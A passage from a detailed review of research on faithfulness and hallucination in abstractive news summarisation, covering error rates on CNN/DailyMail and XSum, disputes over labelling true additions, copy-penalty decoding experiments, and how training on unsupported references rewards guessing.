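| Pointer-Generator | 26.5% | 46% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 39% | 21% |
| BottomUp | 62.6% | 56% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 21% |
| BertSum | 27.2% | 37% | 13% | 10% | 10% | 23% | 10% |
| BART | 23.8% | 25% | 17% | 8% | 4% | 33% | 17% |
| **XSum** | | | | | | | |
| Pointer-Generator | 96.9% | 28% | 34% | 11% | 16% | 1% | 13% |
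| TConvS2S | 89.8% | 24% | 45% | 18% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| TranS2S | 96.9% | 32% | 44% | 15% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| BertS2S | 83.7% | 25% | 38% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 3% |

(The paper's running text gives the rates for BertSum and BART the other way round. Either way, about a quarter of each system's summaries were unfaithful.)

On XSum, out-of-article errors were the most common type for every system, followed by entity errors. On CNN/DailyMail, entity and coreference errors were the most common. Error rates on CNN/DailyMail ranged from 24% to 75% across systems, so training on that dataset did not in itself make a model faithful. Seq2Seq, a recurrent network without the Pointer-Generator's copy switch, had nearly three times the Pointer-Generator's error rate. On XSum, where every system reworded almost everything, error rates ranged only from 84% to 97%.

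Coreference errors are rare in one-sentence summaries. But even a sentence copied unchanged from an article can contain one, for example if it opens with "she" and nothing earlier in the summary says who she is. Durmus and colleagues excluded copied sentences because they assumed nearly all are faithful, so the estimate of 91 for the Pointer-Generator is an upper limit.

People also easily overlook coreference errors. When two of the three workers reported one and the third disagreed, the third had usually seen no error at all. A reader who has just read the article knows who "she" is, and so may not notice the mistake. The true error rate on CNN/DailyMail may therefore be somewhat higher than 43%.

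### Why studies disagree about extrinsic errors

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) read 100 summaries by BART fine-tuned on XSum and classified 60% of the errors as extrinsic and 40% as intrinsic. For CNN/DailyMail, they used 50 summaries by ten older models, from a set in which 14% of the summaries contained errors. Most of these errors were intrinsic, and they typically arose when a model shortened a sentence or fused two. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in hospital after a trip there.

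Durmus and colleagues' crowd workers saw a similar pattern. Conflicts with the article were more common on CNN/DailyMail, while information not found in the article was more common on XSum. In one CNN/DailyMail summary, a system gave March 5, 1898, the birth date of the world's oldest person, as the date of her recent death.

Tang and colleagues got different figures when they pooled the four collections that record types of error, including those of Maynez, Pagnoni and Goyal and their co-authors. They put the extrinsic share of errors at about 70% on XSum and 50% on CNN/DailyMail. XSum still has the higher share, but errors on CNN/DailyMail no longer look mostly intrinsic.

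Much of this comes from how Tang and colleagues translated FRANK's labels. Pagnoni and colleagues equate only their out-of-article category with extrinsic hallucination, but Tang and colleagues also counted entity, predicate and grammatical errors as extrinsic. Under that rule, "Councillor Ann Reed found cracks in two supports" is extrinsic, although every word comes from the article.

Out-of-article errors make up about 4% to 15% of the error labels for the five CNN/DailyMail systems in the table above, but 56% to 74% would be extrinsic under the translated labels. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that an entity error can be intrinsic or extrinsic and that their translation was least accurate for FRANK. Their XSum figure does not depend on the translation because they used Maynez and colleagues' original marks for those systems.

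Annotators can apply the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. Suppose a summary says that Councillor Reed inspected the footbridge. An annotator who asks where the mistake came from will call it intrinsic, because the summary credits Reed with the engineers' work. But "inspected" does not appear in the article, so an annotator looking for missing words will call the same mistake extrinsic.

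This may be why two studies of BART on XSum disagree. Tang and colleagues note that Goyal and Durrett recorded relatively more intrinsic errors, while Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, recorded relatively more extrinsic ones. Cao and Wang's definition of an extrinsic error refers to words not in the source.

Goyal and Durrett compared BART on XSum with much older models on CNN/DailyMail, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the model. Cao and Wang avoided this problem by fine-tuning both BART and PEGASUS on each dataset. Two experienced annotators read 150 summaries for each of the four combinations of model and dataset and discussed their disagreements.

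Extrinsic errors outnumbered intrinsic ones on both datasets, and by a wider margin on XSum, where 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained at least one extrinsic error. These figures exclude additions that the annotators could confirm in Wikipedia, which Cao and Wang counted separately.

So extrinsic errors could make up anywhere from a small minority to more than half of the errors on CNN/DailyMail, depending on the scheme. All of these studies found that they make up a larger share on XSum.

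The mix of errors is different again for prompted models. *HALoGEN* (2025) classified about 100 unsupported statements from their summaries, and 83% were intrinsic. Of the 17 extrinsic ones, 11 came from a single small model, OLMo 7B Instruct. These models had not learned to summarise from XSum's references, so the low share of extrinsic errors fits the idea that the references encouraged additions. But they were also much more capable than the models of 2020, and either difference could have changed the mix.

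### From types of error to causes

Goyal and Durrett suggest that models add outside material on XSum because the reference summaries do. They think models misrepresent the article for a different reason, which is that highly abstractive references train them to combine information from distant parts of it, and the models do this badly. This explanation is plausible and fits the high rates of intrinsic error that Maynez and colleagues found.

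However, none of these studies tested it. Training one architecture on both datasets is enough to show a large difference between them, and that difference appeared with different annotators and architectures. But the datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much each possible cause contributes.

Annotators cannot tell from an error's type what caused it. For example, an article might mention Monday and say in the next sentence that the council closed a footbridge "the same evening", while the model's summary says the council closed it on Tuesday. The model may have learned from its reference summaries to supply a day whether or not the article gives one, or it may have failed to connect "the same evening" with Monday.

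## Unsupported statements that are true

Most counts of unfaithful summaries do not separate false additions from true ones. If an article omits a boxer's first name and the summary adds it, the name counts as an extrinsic hallucination whether it is real or invented. Researchers disagree about whether true additions are errors.

### The case for and against true additions

Maynez and colleagues accept an addition if it is true and improves the summary. They argue that people naturally draw on what they already know when they summarise a text. A good sports report, for example, reflects an understanding of the game. Cao and colleagues agree. In one of their examples, a BART summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" where the article has only "Mr Juncker". Someone who reads only the summary may well need the title.

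On the stricter view, everything in a summary must be traceable to the article. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this matters most in fields such as finance and healthcare, where mistakes have serious consequences. The stricter view also makes summaries easier to check, because a reader can check a faithful summary against the article alone, but a true addition looks just like a false one until somebody looks it up. A model may also add a job title that was correct in its training data but is now out of date.

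Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, apply the strict view to question answering. Their annotators may look up general terms, but not specific events, dates or people. One answer calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar, and the article does not give his job. The annotators must label that sentence "Not Mentioned", which counts as unfaithful, whether or not he holds the post. (The benchmark also has a "Supplementary" label, but it is for remarks that do not address the question, not for true background.)

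Neither side accepts a statement that contradicts the article. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless is unfaithful, although true. Maynez and colleagues likewise told their annotators to reject any summary that contradicted its article.

The dispute is therefore about additions that the article neither supports nor contradicts. The harm in tolerating them depends on how many are false.

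### Few of the early models' unfaithful summaries were true

Maynez and colleagues tested this in 2020 on the four models whose summaries their annotators had already marked for hallucinations. They took the 1,869 summaries with at least one mark and gave each to three annotators, together with the article. The annotators could also use Wikipedia and Google Search. They judged the summary as a whole, and it was factual only if they found support for all the information in it. (Under the unanimity rule for hallucinations, only about 1,530 summaries would qualify, so the 1,869 apparently include summaries that a single annotator had marked.)

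The next table counts an unfaithful summary as factual only if all three annotators judged it factual. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88 to 0.91.

| Model | Faithful | Unfaithful but factual | Faithful or factual | Factual share of the unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator | 24.7% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 3% |
| TConvS2S | 21.5% | 5.4% | 26.9% | 7% |
| TranS2S | 20.7% | 4.6% | 25.3% | 6% |
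| BertS2S | 26.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 11% |

These models still do poorly when true additions are accepted. Even for BertS2S, the best of them, nearly two thirds of the summaries were neither faithful nor factual.

Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, and they say the same of BertS2S's hallucinations. Their appendix supports the general claim, since about 94% of the four models' summaries with an extrinsic hallucination were not factual. For BertS2S, however, 64.1% of all summaries had an extrinsic hallucination and 6.6% had one and were still factual, so 89.7% of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination were erroneous. The figure is 89.3% if intrinsic hallucinations are included. The paper's error is small and may come from treating 6.6% as a share of the hallucinations, when it is a share of all 500 summaries.

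More importantly, these percentages count summaries, not individual additions. Maynez and colleagues print a summary of the Zac Goldsmith article by a fifth model, a fine-tuned GPT. It correctly gives the year of the election as 2016, which the article does not mention, but it also invents a Conservative MP called "Zac Goldwin". Because the summary as a whole is false, the correct year is not counted. The study therefore does not show what share of the added facts were false.

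### About half of BART's added entities were true

In a 2022 paper, Cao and colleagues looked instead at individual entities. They extracted 2,838 entities from 800 BART summaries of XSum test articles. Two of the researchers and three graduate students labelled each one, searching online when the article did not give enough information.

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
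| Added and true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Added and false, or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
| In the article but misused (intrinsic) | 55 | 1.9% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that more than half of the hallucinated entities were factual. This is true of additions alone (51%), but the share falls to 48% if intrinsic errors are included. Some of the 421 additions labelled non-factual may also be true, because annotators used that label whenever they found nothing online to prove or disprove an addition. Details of a minor local story would be especially hard to confirm.

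Half is far more than the 3% to 11% in the earlier study, and much of the gap arises because one figure counts entities and the other counts whole summaries. If a summary has two added entities and each independently has an even chance of being true, both will be true only a quarter of the time. A summary can also be false even if its labelled entities are correct. Cao and colleagues illustrate true additions with a summary that correctly calls Keira Knightley's husband British and places their wedding in France. But it also calls her "Oscar-winning", and she had not won an Oscar, so annotators who judged the whole sentence would have had to reject it.

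BART also had much more general pretraining than the models in the 2020 study, so it had more opportunity to learn that Juncker's first name is Jean-Claude. In that study, BertS2S, the only pretrained model of the four, had the highest share of true additions.

A rough comparison by summary puts the two studies' results closer together than their headline figures do. BART produced 476 false or misused entities across 800 summaries, so at least 40% of the summaries had none. Of BertS2S's summaries, 34.7% were faithful or factual under a stricter test that also covered errors outside entities.

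### What a journalist knows and a model has to guess

Maynez and colleagues left the XSum references out of their second assessment because they were "presumably factual". This is reasonable, though they did not test it. A journalist who writes that a crash happened in Leeds on Tuesday knows this from reporting the story, but a summariser that has learned to supply a place and a day has no basis for them when the article gives neither.

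Whether the model guesses a missing detail correctly depends on the kind of detail. A politician's first name stays the same from one article to the next, and the model may have seen it hundreds of times. But the model cannot learn from old articles on which day a new event happened.

Cao and colleagues' labels fit this explanation. Dates made up 32% of the false additions and 9% of the true ones, while cardinal numbers made up 13% and 4%. The two groups are nearly the same size, so about three quarters of the dates and numbers that BART added were false, while over 60% of the people and over 70% of the places and organisations were true.

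*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) similarly attributes human additions more often to deliberate context and additions by current language models more often to fabrication. Four automatic methods split the summaries into single claims and checked them against outside sources, and human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. When the check used only the source document, human summaries scored below the average of the five models on one dataset, SciNews. These scores don't measure a writer's intentions, but they do show that the choice of evidence can reverse a ranking.

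### Separating true from false additions by probability

A model's probabilities may show when it is guessing. Cao and colleagues used this idea to build a classifier that assesses one entity at a time without looking anything up.

1. A program finds the entities in a summary and blanks out one of them.
2. A language model that cannot see the article computes the probability that this entity fills the blank, given the rest of the summary. This is the *prior*.
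3. Another model computes the same probability with the article in view. This is the *posterior*. The researchers trained this model by hiding a random entity in each XSum reference and having it restore the reference from the article and the remaining words.
4. The program checks whether the entity occurs in the article.
5. The classifier finds the labelled entities whose values on these three measures are most similar, 30 of them in the main test, and assigns the new entity the label that most of them have.

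Separate classifiers of this kind decide whether an entity is hallucinated and whether it is factual. For an entity made up of the word pieces $e_1, \dots, e_n$, with $c$ for the rest of the summary and $A$ for the article, the two probabilities are

$$p_{\text{prior}} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(e_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}, c), \qquad p_{\text{post}} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} Q(e_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}, c, A),$$

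where $P$ is the model without the article and $Q$ the model with it.

An article should provide little evidence for a false addition, so reading it should hardly raise the addition's probability. One BART summary places the 2014 Sydney siege at "the Waverley cafe", but it happened at the Lindt Cafe, and nothing in the article suggests Waverley. Another article mentions a chameleon found in Marl Park and quotes RSPCA Cymru, the Welsh branch of an animal charity. These details make Cardiff a good guess, though the article never names it, and BART's summary correctly places the park there. Cao and colleagues found an average posterior of 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones.

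Removing the posterior lowered the classifier's F1 score for factuality (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 81.8 to 70.3, whereas removing the prior lowered it only to 80.1. The method therefore depends more on how confident a model is after reading the article than on comparing the two probabilities.

The factuality classifier was correct on 91% of the entities in the test set, counting both supported entities and true additions as factual. A rule that rejects every entity missing from the article scored 81%. But about 85% of the labelled entities were factual, so accepting every entity would have scored about 85%. The classifier's accuracy was 78% on labels that Cao and colleagues derived from Maynez and colleagues' annotations, which they describe as noisy.

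Sorting entities into three groups (supported, added and true, added and false) was harder. The method recognised 85% of the true additions but only 56% of the false ones, and it was right about only 61% of the entities it labelled as true additions. It would therefore be a poor way to remove false additions while keeping useful background.

The references provide another check on the classifier, since a journalist who knew the event wrote them. In summaries from a BART model that Cao and colleagues had trained on noisy references, half of the added entities that the classifier accepted also appeared in the reference, compared with 13% of those it rejected. The classifier's judgments are clearly related to truth, but it measures how expected an entity is, so it will accept a wrong name that the model strongly expects and may reject an obscure but correct one. It also misses false statements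 that involve no entity, such as an invented collision with a lorry.

Cao and colleagues also used the posterior to investigate where BART had learned its true additions. They trained a second model to restore entities in CNN/DailyMail references. Many true additions had a high posterior under the XSum model and a very low one under the CNN/DailyMail model. For the entities with the largest difference, they retrieved the ten most similar training articles from each dataset. The entity appeared 2.2 times on average in the XSum articles and 0.8 times in the CNN/DailyMail ones. So fine-tuning on XSum probably trained BART to add facts and also supplied some of those facts.

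### Separate labels for true additions

Gkatzia, Huidrom and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people evaluated hallucinations, and found that definitions and terminology varied substantially. Some recent benchmarks give true additions their own label, which avoids the question of whether they count as hallucinations.

Bao and colleagues call a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome. They label contradictions and untrue additions "unwanted", and cases on which people may disagree "questionable". Annotators applied these labels to 750 summaries by ten prompted models. The summaries came from passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed, so the frequency of each label does not represent ordinary output.

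The ranking of the models depends on whether benign hallucinations are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but came seventh when benign and questionable ones counted too. In 21% of its summaries, the worst fault annotators found was a benign hallucination.

Annotators found the benign label hard to apply consistently. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for telling faithful summaries from unwanted hallucinations, but fell to 0.68 when benign was a third option. The definition may be part of the problem, because annotators must judge both whether a statement has support and whether a reader would welcome it.

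Ding and colleagues criticise that definition as vague and drop the question of what readers want. They label a sentence "Out-Dependent" if the article implies it only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for each such sentence. In one case, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says he won the Masters six times. Anyone who follows golf would call this a paraphrase, but other readers would have to look up what a green jacket means.

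Of 2,044 sentences written by prompted models, 74% were faithful, about 15% were unfaithful and 9% were Out-Dependent. The prompt told the models to rely solely on the passage, so on the strict view the Out-Dependent sentences also broke an instruction. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguously worded, so its error rate depends more on how one counts these disputed sentences than on its clear mistakes.

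## Experiments that vary how much a summary copies

XSum and CNN/DailyMail differ in their articles and references as well as in how much the summaries reword, so training one architecture on each can't isolate the effect of rewording. To isolate it, researchers have kept the dataset fixed and varied how much models copy from the article, either during generation or by selecting the training examples.

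### Penalising copied fragments

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, left the trained model alone and changed decoding, the search for a probable summary. For an article $x$, their program looks for the summary $y$ with the highest value of

$$p(y \mid x) \prod_{f \in F} 2^{-|f|^2/h^2},$$

where $p$ is the model's probability, $F$ is the collection of fragments that $y$ copies from the article, and $|f|$ is the length of a fragment. The setting $h$ is the length at which a single fragment halves the summary's score. With $h = 4$, one copied run of eight words divides the score by 16, while two separate runs of four words divide it by only 4. A smaller $h$ forces more rewording. Dividing by the penalty instead of multiplying by it turns it into a reward for copying. Because the exponents add up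 to a sum of squared fragment lengths, which is also the numerator of density, the constraint in effect pushes density down or up.

Dreyer and colleagues measured abstractiveness with a score they call MINT, which is one minus the harmonic mean of five proportions. Four are the proportions of the summary's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the article. The fifth is the proportion of the summary covered by the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A summary copied from the article as one continuous passage scores 0%.

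They applied the constraint to BART models fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Multi-News, a dataset that pairs groups of news articles with summaries by professional editors. Multi-News inputs are long, so they trained one model on inputs cut to 800 words and another on inputs cut to 500. With 17 combinations of model and setting and 600 summaries for each, they had 10,200 summaries to judge. Crowd workers who had passed a test judged one randomly chosen sentence per summary against the nine most similar sentences from the source. A statistical model combined three workers' answers into one verdict. (The paper writes "factual" for faithful.)

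Each cell gives the share of faithful sentences, with abstractiveness in brackets.

| BART trained on | Copying rewarded, $h=2$ | No constraint | Copying penalised, $h=4$ | Copying penalised, $h=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 94.8% (9.7%) | 91.2% (17.6%) | 87.0% (43.5%) | 76.7% (70.8%) |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 82.2% (26.8%) | 73.5% (37.0%) | 68.5% (56.1%) | 53.5% (76.2%) |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 73.5% (33.6%) | 66.5% (45.9%) | 59.7% (62.3%) | 46.5% (79.7%) |
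| XSum | 51.7% (74.5%) | 45.3% (80.8%) | 43.7% (84.0%) | 40.7% (88.3%) |

For XSum, an additional, stronger reward ($h = 1$) lowered abstractiveness to 55.8% and raised the share of faithful summaries to 53.7%.

Every model became less faithful with each step towards more rewording. Some of these drops could be due to chance, which can move a share based on 600 judgments by about four points, but the overall direction is clear. Between the extreme settings, faithfulness fell by about 3 points on CNN/DailyMail, 4 on XSum and 6 on Multi-News for every ten-point increase in abstractiveness. XSum therefore stands out for its low faithfulness rather than an unusually steep decline.

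The constraint probably doesn't cause errors simply by forcing a model away from the wording it would otherwise produce, because the reward for copying does the same to the XSum model and reduced its errors. On CNN/DailyMail, readers also more often judged the summaries with the milder penalty more informative than the unconstrained ones (46.5% against 36.5%, with the rest undecided), so the penalty did not just damage the text.

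Even in the setting with the most copying, 5% of CNN/DailyMail sentences were unfaithful. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) reports human labels for 1,600 summaries from 16 purely extractive systems. It describes five kinds of problem in copied text, including coreference errors and sentences that mislead out of context.

### How much of the gap between the datasets is rewording

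By a rough estimate, rewording accounts for a little under half of the difference in faithfulness between the XSum and CNN/DailyMail models. Without constraints, the two models are 46 points apart. With the CNN/DailyMail model pushed to 71% abstractiveness and the XSum model held to 75%, they are still 25 points apart.

Dreyer and colleagues make the same comparison by fitting a straight line to each model's results and reading off the faithful share at 50% abstractiveness. They get 84.4% for CNN/DailyMail, 68.9% and 64.4% for the two Multi-News models, and 56.7% for XSum. The XSum figure is an extrapolation, because no setting brought that model below 55.8% abstractiveness.

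The judging probably understated the remaining gap, because Dreyer and colleagues put the introductory sentence back into XSum articles before workers saw them. If the model guessed a first name or a place that appears only in that sentence, the workers could count it as supported. The 45.3% is therefore not comparable with the lower rates from studies that used the article without its introduction.

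A comparison of the two Multi-News models suggests that unsupported references cause part of the remainder, independently of rewording. The models have the same architecture and references, but the 500-word cut removes more of the material that the references mention. At equal abstractiveness, the model trained on shorter inputs was 4.5 points less faithful on the fitted lines. Dreyer and colleagues' explanation is that it had learned to hallucinate more. The difference is modest, though, and the shorter input at test time may have contributed to it.

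### A score adjusted for abstractiveness

Dreyer and colleagues argue that a system can get a high faithfulness rate just by copying, so rates for different systems are not directly comparable. Their remedy is a weighted average of faithfulness $F$ and abstractiveness $A$, in which faithfulness counts twice:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{2F + A}{3}.$$

This gives (2 × 91.2 + 17.6)/3 = 66.7 for the unconstrained CNN/DailyMail model and (2 × 45.3 + 80.8)/3 = 57.1 for the unconstrained XSum model. The gap between the two models falls from 46 points to fewer than 10.

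The adjustment helps when two systems are about equally faithful. On CNN/DailyMail, for example, the Pointer-Generator had a slightly higher faithful share than BART (92.5% against 91.2%). But its abstractiveness was only 5.5%, so BART had the higher adjusted score (66.4 against 63.5).

The adjusted score is a poor guide for anyone who mainly needs correct summaries. Under the formula, two points of abstractiveness make up for one point of faithfulness. The CNN/DailyMail model loses only about 0.3 points of faithfulness for each point of abstractiveness, so its adjusted score keeps rising as it rewords more. With the strongest penalty it reaches (2 × 76.7 + 70.8)/3 = 74.7, the highest of all 17 results, even though the share of unfaithful sentences rises from 9% to 23%. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that no weight is correct in advance. If faithfulness had a weight of four instead of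 two, the unconstrained model would score higher than the heavily penalised one.

### A control that copies as much

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) compare a new method with an ordinary model that copies the same amount, and count the method as progress only if it is more faithful than that model. This way, they don't have to choose how much weight to give copying relative to faithfulness.

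The controls are four BART models, each fine-tuned on a different quarter of a dataset's training examples, which were sorted by coverage (the share of the reference summary's words that come from the article). Plotting the four models gives a curve of faithfulness against coverage. The baseline is a model trained on all the data. For each model, three crowd workers judged the summaries of 200 articles, and the faithfulness score is the share of "faithful" votes.

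Ladhak and colleagues ran these experiments on Gigaword, where the model writes a headline from an article's first sentence, and WikiHow, where it condenses a paragraph of instructions into one sentence. They rejected XSum because so many of its references contain hallucinations, and CNN/DailyMail because its references are too extractive.

The table shows the Gigaword results. The last column gives the score of a control with equal coverage, calculated here by linear interpolation between the four quartile models.

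| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile 1 (least copying) | 50.3% | 71.8 | |
| Quartile 2 | 60.6% | 79.5 | |
| Quartile 3 | 73.6% | 86.7 | |
| Quartile 4 (most copying) | 86.9% | 89.2 | |
| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| DAE-based training | 78.2% | 86.3 | 87.5 |

Loss truncation and DAE-based training are two earlier methods for making summarisers more faithful. Loss truncation drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly, and DAE-based training ignores reference words that an automatic metric marks as unsupported. Both beat the baseline by three to four points but also copied more, and neither beat the control. On WikiHow, loss truncation again fell below the curve, while DAE-based training rose slightly above it.

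Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the earlier gains came from extra copying, but their Gigaword figures support a weaker claim. The control curve rises by only 0.6 points between the baseline's coverage and loss truncation's, while loss truncation gained 3.8 points. The comparison does establish that neither method did better than ordinary training on a suitably extractive quarter of the data. Both fell short of it by about one point, but a difference that small is not reliable with 200 articles.

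The curve does not isolate the effect of rewording either. Low-coverage references probably also contain more outside information, so the first quartile's model may have learned both to reword and to add facts. This could also explain why the third quartile's model was more faithful than the baseline despite copying slightly less, since its training data left out the most abstractive references. On WikiHow, the more extractive quartiles also have longer articles and shorter summaries. Dreyer and colleagues' decoding constraint tests rewording better because it leaves the trained model unchanged.

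Still, the control is useful for testing later claims. Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FactPEGASUS*, used the same Gigaword examples and annotation form to test a model with faithfulness-oriented pretraining and fine-tuning, and it scored above the control curve. On XSum, annotators judged 40% of its summaries faithful, against 25% for an ordinary BART of the same size, but there was no control curve for XSum, so some of that gain may come from copying. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, later measured the coverage of *FactPEGASUS* on XSum at 78%, compared with 72% for a standard fine-tuned T5-Base model.

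Roit and colleagues' results on XSum are harder to attribute to copying. They further trained a large T5 model with a reward for summaries that an entailment classifier judged to follow from the article. In a sample of 100 articles, human raters found 27.3% of the summaries fully supported before this training and 56.6% after it. Coverage rose only from 69% to 75%, and density from 0.79 to 0.98, so the average copied fragment was still very short. Dreyer and colleagues gained just 13 points on XSum from a far larger change in copying, though they used a different model and judged the summaries differently. Part of Roit and colleagues' improvement may come from including less information, as their summaries shrank from about 22 words to 18.

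### Newer language models

Prompted models do not learn their style from a dataset's references, so the amount they copy can be changed without retraining. Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, do this at each step of decoding. Let $L_v$ be the model's raw score for the candidate next word $v$, $s$ the word it has just written, and $B$ the set of two-word runs in the article. The new score is

$$L'_v = L_v + \alpha \quad \text{if } (s, v) \in B, \qquad L'_v = L_v \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

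If the model has just written "council" and the article contains "council closed", "closed" gets a bonus of $\alpha$. For Llama 3.1 8B, $\alpha$ is 3, which multiplies the odds of a word with the bonus against one without it by about 20. On CNN/DailyMail, the bonus changed the model's top choice at about 10% of steps.

Annotators compared Llama's summaries of 50 articles with and without the bonus. They judged the version with the bonus more faithful in 18% of cases, less faithful in 8%, and equally faithful in 74%. Iyer and Caragea call the improvement significant, but only nine summaries were more faithful and four were less so, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. They accept some loss of abstractiveness in exchange. With the bonus, the summaries contained only half as many of the references' novel words. The study has no control that copies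 equally, so it shows at most that more copying helps, and it did not test XSum.

Studies of question answering also associate copying with faithfulness. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, compared six models' answers to 839 questions about supplied texts, using answers in which annotators had marked the hallucinated words. Models whose answers had higher coverage and density hallucinated less. Prompts that made a model build its answer from copied sentences also raised its faithfulness scores, but those scores came from automatic metrics, which may favour copied wording. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports the highest automatic faithfulness scores for extractive summaries of retrieved documents. Extracting sentences first and then rewriting them scored nearly as high, so some rewording seems to reduce faithfulness only slightly.

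Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, studied what copying means for the reader. They defined five kinds of answer with citations:

- a list of source passages
- quotations joined by a few words
- a paraphrase of the quotations
- an "entailed" answer, which may condense the sources and draw conclusions from them but may not add claims
- a free answer, which may add claims without a citation

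Human annotators rated seven systems, most of them built on GPT-4, on 480 questions. From the most extractive to the most abstractive systems, perceived usefulness rose by up to 200%, while the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%. Much of that fall is a matter of definition, because free answers are allowed to contain uncited claims. The effect on checking time is more informative. Annotators needed over 40% longer to check a paraphrase against its sources than to check a quotation, and up to three times as long for some free answers, so even faithful rewording makes more work for readers.

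### Choosing the faithful rewording

If the trade-off were a law, a summary that copied less would always be less faithful. Several results contradict this. On CNN/DailyMail, Dreyer and colleagues measured almost the same abstractiveness for BottomUp and BART, at about 17%, but found 67% of BottomUp's sentences faithful and 91% of BART's. Human writers are another exception. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, their summaries used a more varied vocabulary than those of five language models from 2026 and followed the order of the source less closely, yet annotators rated them more faithful. (That study did not measure copying directly.)

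Ladhak and colleagues tested the point with an oracle, a procedure that uses human judgments to select summaries. For each article, it took the four quartile models' summaries, kept those that annotators had rated most faithful, and picked the one that copied least. On Gigaword, the selected summaries scored 98 for faithfulness with 64% coverage, compared with 83 and 76% for the baseline. On WikiHow, they scored 99 with 73% coverage, compared with 88 and 83% for the baseline. (One of the paper's tables appears to swap the two WikiHow columns; the figures here follow the other tables.) The same annotator votes were used to select the summaries and to score them, so votes that were favorable by chance inflate the scores, and new annotators would probably give lower ones. Still, for most articles at least one of the four models apparently produced a faithful summary, often without copying much.

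Summaries that copy less thus tend to contain more errors, because rewording gives a model more opportunities to make them. How many it makes depends on the model and its training.

Ladhak and colleagues trained a selector to find the faithful summary without human votes by fine-tuning FactCC, a BERT-based classifier, on their annotations. It scored each of the four candidates and chose the least extractive one above a threshold. On Gigaword, its choices scored 84.2 for faithfulness at 65% coverage, about 2.5 points above the control curve and slightly better than the baseline, with much less copying than the baseline. The oracle scored 14 points higher at almost the same coverage. A stricter threshold raised the selector's score to 88.0 but also raised coverage to 80%, more than the baseline's. The classifier often could not tell which of the reworded summaries were faithful, so its safest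 choice was usually the one that copied more.

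## Experiments that change the training data or the training loss

When Dreyer and colleagues made their XSum and CNN/DailyMail models copy to a similar degree, the XSum model was still 25 points less faithful. XSum's references are a likely cause of much of that gap, because about three quarters of them contain something the article doesn't support. Researchers have tested this by removing such references from the training data or by changing the loss to exclude unsupported words.

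### Why the usual loss rewards guessing

As explained earlier, each word $w_t^*$ of a reference adds $-\log P(w_t^*)$ to the loss, whether or not the article supports it. Take 100 invented training articles about football clubs signing players. No article gives the length of the contract or any hint of it, but every reference does: two years in 50 references, three in 30 and one in 20. Since nothing in the articles separates these cases, the model can do no better than use the same probabilities $q_2$, $q_3$ and $q_1$ every time. Over the 100 references, the words for the length add

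$$-50\log q_2 - 30\log q_3 - 20\log q_1$$

to the loss. The three probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and under that limit the sum is lowest when they equal the frequencies in the references.

| Probability of two, three and one year | Probability of giving no length | Loss over 100 references |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | 103 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 231 |
| 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.90 | 333 |

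The model in the last row nearly always omits the length and writes something like "a new contract". It is the only model that would usually be faithful, and it has by far the highest loss.

With the probabilities in the top row, a search for the most probable summary writes "two-year" for every signing and is correct for half of them. Drawing a contract length at random from the same probabilities would be correct for only 38%. Training on more articles of the same kind would not help, because the model would just learn the same frequencies more exactly.

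*Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about real player signings in XSum. In a sample of 43 reference summaries, all gave the player's full name, 88% gave his position and 78% gave the length of the deal, often without support in the article. The researchers also worked out that if a summary's probability rises with the probability of the detail in it, a model's most probable summary includes the detail whenever its most likely value is more probable than leaving it out. References omit the position only about 12% of the time, so a guess of "midfielder" needs a probability of just over 12% to be included, even though it would then usually be wrong.

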